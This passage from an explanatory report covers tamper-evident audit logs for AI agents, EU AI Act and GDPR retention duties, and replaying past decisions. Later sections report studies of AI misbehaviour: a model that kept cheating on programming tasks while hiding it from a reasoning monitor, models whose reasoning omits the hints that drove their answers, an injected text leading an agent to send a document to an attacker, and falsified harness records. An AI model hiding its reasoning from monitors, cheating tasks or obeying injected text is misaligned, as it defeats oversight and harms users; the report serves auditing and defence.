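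Certificate Transparency applies these ideas to the certificates that identify websites. Its public logs now protect billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026), which uses the same design for agents' actions. An organisation can also send its root to a timestamping authority, which signs the root together with the time. *Mandato* (2026) suggests using a provider that qualifies under the EU's eIDAS regulation, because the timestamped roots would then carry a legal presumption of integrity.

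### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined these layers for agents and measured each one. Their recorder intercepts every tool call, writes an event that covers the proposal, the checks, any approval and the result, and adds it to a hash chain. After every 100 events, it closes an epoch by building a Merkle tree with root M(t). It then links the epochs:

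R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1))

The recorder anchors R(t) on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. The blockchain stores only the 32-byte root and a pointer to the previous root. The operator keeps the events and can encrypt them so that an auditor with the keys to three of 1,000 events cannot read the rest.

The main tests used synthetic runs of up to 10,000 tool calls. The researchers tried each kind of tampering at ten positions in a log.

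| Layers | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions found | Reordering found | Forks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 microseconds | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Structured events and hash chain | 48.2 microseconds | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Merkle tree added | 48.8 microseconds | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Anchoring added | 47.6 microseconds | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

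The chain alone did not reveal changes to the last event, because no later event contained its fingerprint. A fork is a second version of the log that shares its beginning with the first. Each version is internally consistent, so only a comparison with the anchored root reveals the fork.

The paper's own results show that the full system takes 48 microseconds and uses 512 bytes per event in total, about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more than a plain log, although the paper presents the totals as what the system adds. On 38 events from real runs of the programming agent SWE-agent, it added about 14 microseconds. None of these delays would matter for a refund, nor would the roughly 30 milliseconds taken by the slowest 1% of events. Those events were slow mainly because the recorder signs a blockchain transaction at the end of each epoch, which a production system could do in the background.

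The detection rates show that the mechanism works as designed, but testing ten positions per attack provides little evidence of how it would perform against a resourceful attacker. After a break-in, detecting that someone has cut off the end of the log also requires a copy on another machine.

Anchoring 100,000 events at 100 per epoch would cost about $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. These projections use measured computing effort and assumed prices. The cost depends on the number of roots, not the number of events. Anchoring one root an hour would cost the shop roughly $165 a day on Ethereum or less than 10 cents on the cheaper network, but an intruder could rewrite up to an hour of records before the next root was anchored.

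For this money, two parties in a dispute get a reference point without first agreeing on whom to trust. That could matter if one company's agent gave a task to another's. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that a timestamping authority or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler if the parties agree on one, and that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits. They compared these options without testing them. A timestamping authority is probably enough for the shop. Whichever option it uses, the shop also has to keep the actual records.

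### Missing records

The Agent Flight Recorder explicitly excludes completeness from its goals and protects only the events that reach it. An operator who holds the whole chain can also delete a record and reseal the rest. If the shop deletes the 240-euro refund from the toy chain, the remaining refunds of 80 and 150 euros give the fingerprints 080 and 630, and the shorter log passes the check.

Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a remedy for this. Halo-record is a small open-source package by Brian Kuan that writes a hash-chained log from inside an agent. An outside witness regularly stores the record count and the latest fingerprint. If the witness had stored "3 records, 470", a log with two records that ends in 630 would not match. A witness that the shop runs itself proves nothing to a customer. This argument is sound, though Kuan benefits from it because he plans to fund the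 project by selling a hosted witness service.

The witness can't detect that a record is missing if the harness never wrote it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this by comparing two possible histories. In the first, an employee approved every large refund. The second adds a large refund that nobody approved and that the harness left out of the log. The log, its signatures and its published roots are identical in both, so no sound method that reads only these can conclude that the shop complied with R1. *Mandato* claims that an auditor with the log and its timestamped roots can verify completeness without trusting the operator. By Zhao's argument, this can be true only of records that entered the log.

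An auditor can refute the claim that the shop followed R1 by finding one large refund without approval, provided that the record of approvals is complete. Supporting the claim is harder because the auditor needs evidence that no refund is missing from the record.

Operators can also lose records by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in which programs writing to the same ledger at the same time lost 9.66% of the records with two writers and 31.32% with eight, without any error message. The Agent Flight Recorder avoids simultaneous writes by sending all events through a single writer.

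Numbering the records can reveal some of these losses. *HANSARD* (2026) gives each channel, such as tool calls or memory writes, its own sequence, so a jump from 41 to 43 shows that a record is missing. Sharif's draft recommends closing each session with a record count and requires a special entry after a crash to mark the gap. Sequence numbers can't reveal a payment that bypassed the recorder. The shop could also hide a missing record by renumbering the rest before resealing them, unless someone outside had already received the old numbers.

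### Comparing the log with someone else's

The payment company keeps its own record of every refund, and the shop can't edit it. Because both logs contain the action identifier, a program can compare them every night, in both directions:

| Action | Shop's log | Payment company's log | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| act-90417 | 240 euros, confirmed | 240 euros paid | The records agree |
| act-90502 | 60 euros, unknown | 60 euros paid | The confirmation got lost |
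| act-90533 | 95 euros, confirmed | Nothing | The shop's log is wrong, or the company's is incomplete |
| None | Nothing | 310 euros paid | Money moved without a record in the shop's log |

The last row doesn't prove that the agent broke R1. In a similar example that Zhao invented, a firm's log has a valid signature and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four. The fourth came from an account that people also used, so nobody could tell whether the agent had sent it. If the refund agent had an account that nobody else used, that account would show whether the agent was responsible for the 310 euros.

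Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of comparison on programming agents in *Hearsay*. They placed a second recorder outside the harness to log all traffic with the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They then altered the harness's records and compared the two accounts. On 84 runs, using rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records. The best model reading the records without the second account noticed only about half of the alterations in an earlier set.

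The comparison also found gaps that nobody had planted. When a model sent several tool calls at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply without recording the reply or the rejection. Its records were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs, yet each record looked complete. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

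The operator could still falsify the second recorder's log. To test for this, the researchers compared the log with the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every call matched byte for byte. However, an attacking model that knew the rules got 35 false entries past the comparison by reusing genuine sentences, until a one-line fix prevented this. The test was also limited to tasks that lasted at most seven minutes.

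For the shop, the payment company's log covers payments, and the model provider's copies, where available, cover what the model proposed. Neither contains the approvals, so the program that collects approvals should run on a separate system with its own log. For R2, the customers have copies of the agent's messages, but the shop can't collect those every night, so a separate messaging service could keep a second copy.

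In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's requests produce the evidence. A payment company, for example, would sign a receipt for each request, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds in Figuera's tests. No services issue such receipts yet, and they have little reason to start. The agent may also act through a service that doesn't issue them, and a service could collude with the operator. The public log could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and those ten would still pass every check.

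### When the log is unavailable

The rule that the harness sends no payment it can't log also prevents some gaps, but it stops refunds whenever the log store is down. A log store that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If the payment system is equally reliable and the two fail independently, refunds stop for about 17.5 hours a year instead of 8.8. With a second log store, and a harness that needs only one of them, the log's share of the downtime falls to about half a minute. That estimate is too low if both stores depend on the same network. An intruder could also stop all refunds by filling up the log's disk.

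Refunds can usually wait a few hours, so the shop should accept the delay. An agent that restarts failed servers is a harder case, because the failure it has to repair may also have taken down the log. Its operator could let it write to a local disk during an outage and copy the records later, but they could be lost if the machine fails before they are copied.

The harness can let an action proceed before every protection on its record is in place. The Agent Flight Recorder lets actions continue when the blockchain is unreachable, which only lengthens the period in which someone could rewrite recent records. The shop can likewise let payments continue when its timestamp service is unreachable, and stop them only when the harness can't write the record itself.

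Like the gate, this rule can't stop a payment that bypasses the harness, such as one made by an old script that contains the payment password. The shop should therefore give the password only to the refund tool and use the nightly comparison to look for payments from any other source.

### False statements in an intact log

An agent might record that a customer's photo shows a cracked water tank when the customer never sent a photo. The hash chain shows that this statement hasn't been altered since it was stored, and the signature shows which recorder stored it, but neither shows that it is true.

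Dai and colleagues demonstrated the problem by making a harness falsify its own record while writing it. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. Its hash chain verified in all 28 runs, but the outside log revealed the falsification each time.

Even an outside log can be wrong if it records only one side. In a further experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before either the model or the record received the result, so the log of model traffic contained the same false result. The log of processes showed the change in all 11 runs where it happened, because it held the test program's exit code. The shop can check the cracked tank similarly, by looking for the photo among the attachments its mail server received.

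## Retention, privacy and legal duties

The shop can look for a photo of a cracked tank only while its mail server still has the attachments, so somebody has to decide how long to keep each kind of record. Record-keeping rules set minimum periods, but data protection law requires the shop to delete personal data it no longer needs.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

Most of the record-keeping duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, follow its performance after release, and monitor its daily operation.

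The article lists minimum log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. These systems must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. R1 depends on a similar field, the approver's name. Developers of all other high-risk systems have to work out which fields matter.

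The Act distinguishes between the provider, who develops a system and releases it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. Both must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* for providers, the European Commission's *Article 26* for deployers). Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

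These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission may also limit the logging duties for some of these products where product law already gives equivalent protection. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so a late technical standard would not postpone them again.

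A high-risk system already in service on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The Omnibus does not specify whether replacing an agent's model counts as a significant change. An operator who wants to argue that the replacement isn't significant will need the old manifests and test results.

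### Which agents are high-risk

The refund agent is probably outside the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list in Annex III as exhaustive and classify a system by its intended purpose. The guidelines are not binding, but they give a fairly clear answer for many agents:

| Intended purpose of the agent | High-risk under Annex III? |
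|---|---|
| Deciding on refunds for a shop | No, the list has no such use |
| Writing and merging the shop's code | No, for the same reason |
| Changing server settings | Only as a safety component of critical infrastructure |
| Screening job applicants | Yes, unless a narrow exemption applies |
| Judging whether a customer can afford to pay in instalments | Yes, because it assesses a person's creditworthiness |
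| Judging a company's credit from its accounts | No, the listed use covers only people |

An agent that is high-risk under the EU AI Act stays high-risk even if a human approves its actions. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't change this, because the European Commission assesses linked agents as one system if they jointly serve a listed purpose. The Act exempts systems that do only minor work, such as narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people.

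If a company's sales material presents a general-purpose agent as suitable for almost anything, then under the draft, high-risk uses would count as part of the agent's purpose. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promotes them. A customer can also take on the provider's duties by changing the agent's purpose. If the shop started using its refund agent to screen job applicants, it would have to meet the provider's logging duties itself.

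The Act's one requirement for the refund agent is that it tell customers they are dealing with an AI system. This has applied to chatbots that handle customer queries since 2 August 2026, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* explains. The Act doesn't require a log of the notice, but keeping one would help the shop show that it complied.

### The unfinished logging standard

Companies that must comply with Article 12 still lack a finished European standard. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for AI system logging. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had just reached the final draft stage. DIN, the German standards body, already uses the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026 in its entry *Artificial intelligence*, but still lists the European version as a project.

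A separate European standard, prEN 18229-1, entered its enquiry stage on 28 May 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date, about six months before the first high-risk duties apply. A company that waits for the final standard will have little time to add missing fields to its harness.

### Drug manufacturers and broker-dealers

Some industries have had to keep audit trails for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration's rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, dates from 1997 and covers records that the agency's other rules require and that companies keep electronically. The system must log who created, changed or deleted an entry and when. Changes must not hide earlier values, and the company must keep the trail for as long as the record. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or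 approval. An approval signed this way would contain most of what R1 requires.

Part 11 has no separate rules for learned components. It requires the company to validate its system for accuracy, reliability and consistent performance, which is difficult with an LLM.

The European Commission published draft Annex 22, which covers AI in drug manufacturing, for consultation in July 2025. In functions critical to patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft would allow only models that have stopped learning and always give the same output for the same input. It would exclude LLMs from those functions and require a qualified person to check their output elsewhere. Aviation's first rules for machine learning set similar limits on its use in the most dangerous functions.

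Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission requires US broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep business communications for at least three years, and ledgers and similar books for six. Since 2023, they have been able to choose between storing electronic records where nobody can overwrite or erase them and keeping an audit trail of every change and deletion that allows them to recreate the original.

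The rule makes no exception for text that a model wrote. FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, confirmed in 2024 that its own rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. If a broker's LLM agent promised a customer free trades, the firm would have to keep that message. It is less clear whether the prompt that produced the message also counts as a business communication.

Some US states have added their own duties. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. This requirement covers an agent that screens job applicants but not one that pays refunds.

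### When a compliant log explains nothing

Suppose an agent ranks a job applicant last and a recruiter rejects her. The log contains her application, the model version, the ranking, the recruiter's name and the time of the rejection. This log could plausibly satisfy Article 12 of the EU AI Act, but it doesn't show why the model ranked her last or whether the recruiter read her application.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs are not enough to comply when people and AI work together on high-risk decisions. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation and oversight that nobody exercised, and proposes recording these interactions as well. This is good advice for gathering evidence, but the claim that the law requires it is less convincing. Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" and does not mention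 roles or delegation, so a court could decide either way.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions, but it doesn't specify which records the deployer must use to produce one. The drug and securities rules mainly protect the record from unnoticed changes, so a firm could comply with them without knowing why its model wrote a particular sentence.

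### What data protection law adds

A full record of the refund agent's work contains a lot of personal data. The prompts include customers' names, addresses and past orders. They may also include health information, such as a customer's explanation that she missed the return deadline because she was in hospital. The approval records also contain personal data about Lena Janssens, including how quickly she makes decisions.

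The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company keep personal data only as long as its stated purpose requires. The Omnibus confirms that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, except for two provisions, one on correcting bias and one on supervised test environments. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. The operator of a recruitment agent can rely on this minimum, but the shop can't because its agent isn't high-risk.

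The shop therefore needs another reason for each type of record. Tax law usually requires it to keep payment records for years. EU consumer law makes sellers liable for faults that appear within two years of delivery, so the shop has a good reason to keep its messages to customers for somewhat longer than that. Customers can ask the shop to delete their data, but the GDPR makes exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims. A possible schedule looks like this:

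| Record | Kept for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payment, approval and gate decision | The period in tax law | Accounts and R1 |
| Messages to and from the customer | Two and a half years | Disputes about faults and R2 |
| Full prompts and tool results | Six months | Investigating the agent's mistakes |
| Anything about an open dispute | Until the dispute ends | Legal claims |

The six-month retention period for full prompts is a judgement, not a legal requirement. If a customer complains after a year, the shop can still read the promise the agent made to her, but it no longer has the full prompt the model received.

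### Deleting text without breaking the log

When an operator deletes old records from a hash chain, a checker can't tell the lawful deletion from tampering. The simplest solution is to keep the text in a separate store and only its hash in the permanent log. The operator can then delete the text without changing the chain.

A plain hash can reveal the data it is supposed to hide. Suppose a log in Sharif's draft format stores only a hash of a refund call's arguments, which are a four-digit order number and an amount of up to 1,000 euros. There are 10,000 possible order numbers and 100,000 possible amounts in cents, which makes a billion combinations. A computer that tests ten million hashes a second can try them all in 100 seconds and find the match. A long conversation is much harder to guess, but an attacker who already knows all of it except a phone number can find the number in the same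 way.

A keyed hash prevents this by mixing a secret key into the calculation, so an outsider without the key can't test guesses. The shop still can, so the data remains personal data in its hands. An auditor also needs the key to check a record, and if the shop uses one key for everything, she can then test guesses about every customer. A better method is to create a new random value for each record, include it in the hash and store it with the text. Once the shop has deleted the text and the random value, nobody can practically use the remaining hash to test a guess.

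Deleting text from backups and append-only storage is harder. Encryption offers a way around the problem:

1. The harness creates a new key for each conversation and encrypts the text with it.
2. It stores the encrypted text and adds its fingerprint to the hash chain.
3. It keeps the key in a separate store that allows deletion.
4. When the retention period ends, a program destroys the key.

Deleting the key makes every copy of the encrypted text unreadable, including those on old backups, but the chain still passes its check. This works only if no copy of the key survives, nobody has saved the decrypted text elsewhere, and the encryption remains secure for as long as the copies exist. If the shop loses a key by accident, it can no longer read the evidence encrypted with that key.

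Key destruction also gives a dishonest operator a convenient way to get rid of evidence. The shop should therefore log each deletion:

```
Deletion:      del-2207, 12 April 2027
Content:       model inputs for conversation c-1046
Method:        key k-1046 destroyed
Reason:        six-month limit for full prompts
Open dispute:  none
Run by:        retention program, version 4
```

An auditor can compare these entries with the schedule and ask, for example, why the shop destroyed one key after three weeks and all the others after six months.

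The shop could also remove personal details before storage, but redaction software can miss a name or delete something important. If it masks all dates, "you will have the full amount by Friday" loses "Friday", the word that could make it a promise. The shop should keep the exact text of its messages while R2 disputes are likely, and limit who can read it. The permanent log also needs protection, because order numbers and employees' names are personal data even without the conversations.

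### The model provider's copy

The shop can't rely on the model provider to store its prompts, because the provider usually deletes them long before a dispute ends. In 2025, OpenAI's standard practice was to delete its abuse-monitoring logs for API customers after 30 days, unless the law required it to keep them. On those terms, its copy of a conversation from 12 October would be gone by mid-November.

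Some business customers can get zero-retention terms, under which the provider generally does not store prompts and replies after answering. This protects customers' data but removes the outside copy that Dai and colleagues used to check their second recorder. A business with these terms has to keep its own copy of every model call, preferably through a recorder outside the harness.

A provider may also have to keep data longer than its customers expect. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect API customers with zero-retention terms.

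The AI Act's retention duties in Articles 19 and 26 apply to the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system, so they don't cover a company that only supplies the model an agent runs on. However, the amended Article 25 requires that supplier and the system's provider to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The operator of a high-risk agent could use that agreement to settle how long the supplier keeps its copy of the records and how to request it.

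### What storage costs

The shop's records of state transfers take up about 57 gigabytes a year without the full texts. If each of the 10,000 daily conversations involves six model calls with an average input of 8,000 tokens, at about four bytes per token, the full texts would add about 192 kilobytes per conversation, or about 700 gigabytes a year.

Most of that text is repetition, because every call resends the instructions and the history. If the shop stores each piece of text once and refers to it by its fingerprint, the new text might come to 12 kilobytes per conversation, or 44 gigabytes a year. Photos need far more space. If 2,000 conversations a day include a three-megabyte photo, the photos add 2,190 gigabytes a year. The table assumes a price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month:

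| What the shop keeps | Size after one year | Monthly cost by then |
|---|---|---|
| Records without full texts | 57 GB | About 1 euro |
| Records and each text stored once | 101 GB | About 2 euros |
| Records and every full model input | 758 GB | About 15 euros |
| Records, every full model input and photos | 2,948 GB | About 59 euros |

Backups and search software could multiply these figures several times, and a coding agent with long histories would need much more space per task. Even so, the refund agent's storage would probably cost less than the staff time spent answering requests to see or delete personal data. Since the price of storage makes little difference, the shop should base its retention periods on what it may need to prove and what it has a lawful reason to keep.

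## Replaying and explaining a past decision

Suppose a customer complains in November that the agent promised her free return postage in October. The shop keeps full prompts for six months, so it can still read everything it sent to the model before that reply. It can use playback, which steps through the run with the recorded model outputs and never calls the model, or re-execution, which sends the recorded input to the model again and may get a different answer.

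During playback, the harness reads the model outputs and tool results from the record and passes any tool call to the gate. Only ordinary code runs, so it should behave as it did in October. The harness can check this by rebuilding each prompt and comparing its hash with the stored one. A mismatch means the code, or a text the code loads, has changed since the run.

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
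| What did the agent write, and what did the gate decide? | Playback |
| Would a new version of G1 have held this refund? | Playback with the new gate |
| Was the promise typical of the agent or a rare slip? | Re-execution, many times |
| Did a particular note in memory lead to the promise? | Re-execution with and without the note |

Playback with a new gate is valid only up to the first decision that differs from the record. If the new gate blocks a call that the old one allowed, the later outputs in the record no longer apply, because the model generated them after receiving the result of the allowed call.

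Re-execution needs every component in the release manifest, including the model. Release 41 used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic retires on 30 November. After that date, the shop can still play back the October conversation but can't re-execute it. During any re-execution, the tools should return their recorded results so that they can't make a payment.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

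One reason a replay can give a different answer is the deliberate randomness in how the model picks each token. A seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, can fix these picks, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that it does nothing about differences in the underlying arithmetic. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random picks, because the model then always takes the highest-scoring token, but the answers still vary.

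Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A model's token scores come from very long sums of this kind. The differences are usually too small to have an effect, but when two tokens almost tie, they can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text.

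Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, attributes varying LLM outputs to changes in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, rather than to the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. The same matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor gives exactly the same result every time. But batch size depends on how busy the service is, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. A customer's reply can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment, which the shop has no way of recording.

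To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight had "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

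Prefix reuse can also make outputs vary. The server keeps its calculations for the start of a prompt and uses them again when the next request starts the same way, as an agent's usually does. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this with requests sent one at a time at temperature zero, so batch size couldn't vary. With prefix reuse off, repeated runs matched in every token. Turning it on changed 37.4% of the multi-step tool-use episodes for one small model, and 82.5% when the server stored the model's weights with only four bits each. When the researchers restored the cache to the same state, the runs repeated exactly. The server was therefore deterministic, but its output depended on the state of the cache as well as the request.

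In a smaller test on school mathematics, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. For the shop, this means T2's failure rate may stay the same while a single promise appears or disappears for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

### The cost of identical answers

An operator that runs its own model can remove this variation only if it controls the whole system. Fixing the order of the sums doesn't help if the scheduler or the cache passes them different input (*Vosti*, 2026). LMSYS, the group behind the open-source server SGLang, built on the Thinking Machines work to add a deterministic mode, described in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

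The slowdown can be large. In a test with 1,000 short requests, Thinking Machines Lab's software took 55 seconds, or 42 after an improvement, compared with 26 for the standard version. The improved version thus took 61.5% longer than the standard one, and its throughput was 38% lower. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) incorrectly gives the loss of throughput as 61.5%. The paper puts SGLang's later overhead at about 34%.

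One request that needs a repeatable answer can also slow down the others on the same server. In *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens a second, but only about 415 when one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer. *LLM-42* instead lets the model write at full speed and then recalculates short stretches in a fixed order. If the two versions differ, the server goes back to the last token that matched. The check adds work only for requests that need repeatable answers, and more than half of requests never have to go back. *CoRun* (2026) controls the batch size instead and reports 15 to 324% more throughput than software that keeps answers repeatable at any batch size.

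The shop rents its model, so it depends on what providers offer:

- OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023 that made outputs "mostly" deterministic. Responses also carried a fingerprint of the model and infrastructure, which changed when OpenAI updated them.
- Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, warns that answers can differ even if the seed and the fingerprint match.
- Anthropic states that results are not fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.0.

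A customer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that the parameter is deprecated in one of the company's interfaces and missing from its newer one. The shop can't set the temperature to zero, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejects a custom temperature. Gond and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that people mostly used deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

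If the original run and the rerun were both deterministic, reproducing the reply word for word would be strong evidence that nobody had altered the record. But it wouldn't explain why the agent made the promise in that reply.

### Text left in a cache

Rounding differences are accidental, but a cache can also contain text that the application treats as deleted. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), a study of abandoned attempts cited by Shah and Kathrotia, reports this happening.

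Zhang and Yang's agent had to send a sensitive document to a company's finance desk. While exploring, it read a text that gave an attacker's address as the recipient. The application rejected that attempt and removed it from the history, but the server session kept its cached calculations for the deleted text. Zhang and Yang sent identical tokens to two versions of the session, one with the leftover cache and one with a cache rebuilt from the cleaned history.

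The agent sent the document to the attacker in 25 of 63 cases with the leftover cache and in none with the rebuilt one. The 63 cases covered seven families of open models, three ways of delivering the text and three wordings. With the leftover cache, two models sent the document in all nine of their cases and three never sent it. Even a neutral sentence that mentioned the recipient but gave no instruction led the agent to send it in 7 of 21 cases.

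Zhang and Yang also ruled out cache length as the cause. When they replaced only the attacker's words in the rejected text with the same number of neutral tokens, all 25 failures disappeared.

The fault occurs only if an application keeps a session's cache after abandoning an attempt. It doesn't affect caches that reuse calculations only for text in the current request. Zhang and Yang list the hidden caches of commercial providers as unknown, so the result doesn't show how often the fault affects hosted agents.

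An investigator could be misled if she re-executed the logged request with a fresh cache. The agent would choose the finance desk every time, and she might conclude that the original error was a fluke. A log of requests records all of the model's input only if the server used nothing besides those requests.

### Whether the stated reasoning is the reason

An employee could ask the agent why it promised free postage. The model would write a new explanation after reading the transcript, without access to the calculations behind the October reply. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. Later tokens depend on that reasoning, but it can still leave out what decided the outcome.

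*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested two early models on multiple-choice questions with prompts that favoured a wrong answer. Some prompts contained worked examples in which the correct option was always "A", and others included an answer suggested by the user. Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points, and the models' explanations supported the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern or the suggestion.

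*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) repeated the idea with models trained to reason at length. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in metadata. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model in environments that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. The model learned to follow the hints almost always, but in most of the environments it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

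Another design alters the written reasoning and checks whether the final answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake. Cutting it short changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three other tasks. On those three, the answer was mostly fixed before the model finished writing its reasoning.

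Defenders of written reasoning reply that it can be useful even when incomplete. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used a second model to detect cheating on programming tasks. It caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it could see only the actions. But when they trained the monitored model to avoid suspicious thoughts, it kept cheating and stopped writing about it.

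*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner et al., 2025) adds that if a task is too hard for a model to do without written steps, the important steps have to appear in the text. This argument works well for long, difficult plans, but it helps little with R2, because a model can promise free postage without writing out any steps.

The experiments suggest that the investigator has a good lead if the reasoning mentions a note that the customer always gets free postage, but learns little if it doesn't. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the note caused the promise, and that the reasoning would mention the note 25% of the time if it was the cause and never otherwise. Finding no mention lowers her estimate only to 43% (0.375 / 0.875).

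These rates come from older models and may not hold for current ones, but there is no reason to assume they have improved. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its earlier models.

A company that runs an agent may not receive the model's full reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, its Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, return a summary of the reasoning by default and supply the full text only in encrypted form. The company cannot check what the summary leaves out, but the summary is still worth keeping because it can suggest which input to test.

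### Finding the step that went wrong

A refund conversation has about ten steps, so a person can read all of it. Longer runs with several agents may have hundreds, and an error in one step may become visible only much later. Researchers have therefore tested whether a model can read the log of a failed run and find the step that caused the failure.

Who&When is a collection of such logs with the responsible agent and step marked in each. Shah and Kathrotia report that the best of the three methods first tried on it found the right step in only 14.2% of cases. They add that models also did poorly on TRAIL, another set of logs in which people have marked the errors.

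The 14.2% is now out of date. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reran the early methods with three current models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, and compared those methods with a new one, DeFA. The ranges below cover the three models. Who&When Pro is a newer collection in which researchers deliberately inserted the errors.

| Method | Exact step, Who&When | Within three steps, Who&When | Exact step, Who&When Pro |
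|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 14.7–17.9% | 60.9–72.8% | 68.3–71.7% |
| Judge one step at a time | 22.3–27.2% | 59.2–60.9% | 66.0–71.7% |
| Keep halving the log | 31.5–37.5% | 60.9–64.7% | 64.3–70.3% |
| DeFA | 48.9–52.7% | 69.0–71.7% | 76.3–80.3% |

DeFA first has a model work out which steps used the results of which earlier ones. It then looks for suspicious steps, traces where each one got its information and what later steps did with it, and picks the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one example, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. It fetched a correct table at step 12, overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and answered five films instead of six at step 19. Following the links back from the wrong total leads to step 16.

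The scores depend more on the benchmark than on the method. The simplest method scores about 70% on Who&When Pro, well above DeFA's score on the original collection, so the 80% is not a good estimate of accuracy on real failures. DeFA's lead also shrinks when the investigator only needs to know roughly where to look. When answers within three steps of the error counted as correct, DeFA came first with only one of the three models, and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading the whole log at once did better.

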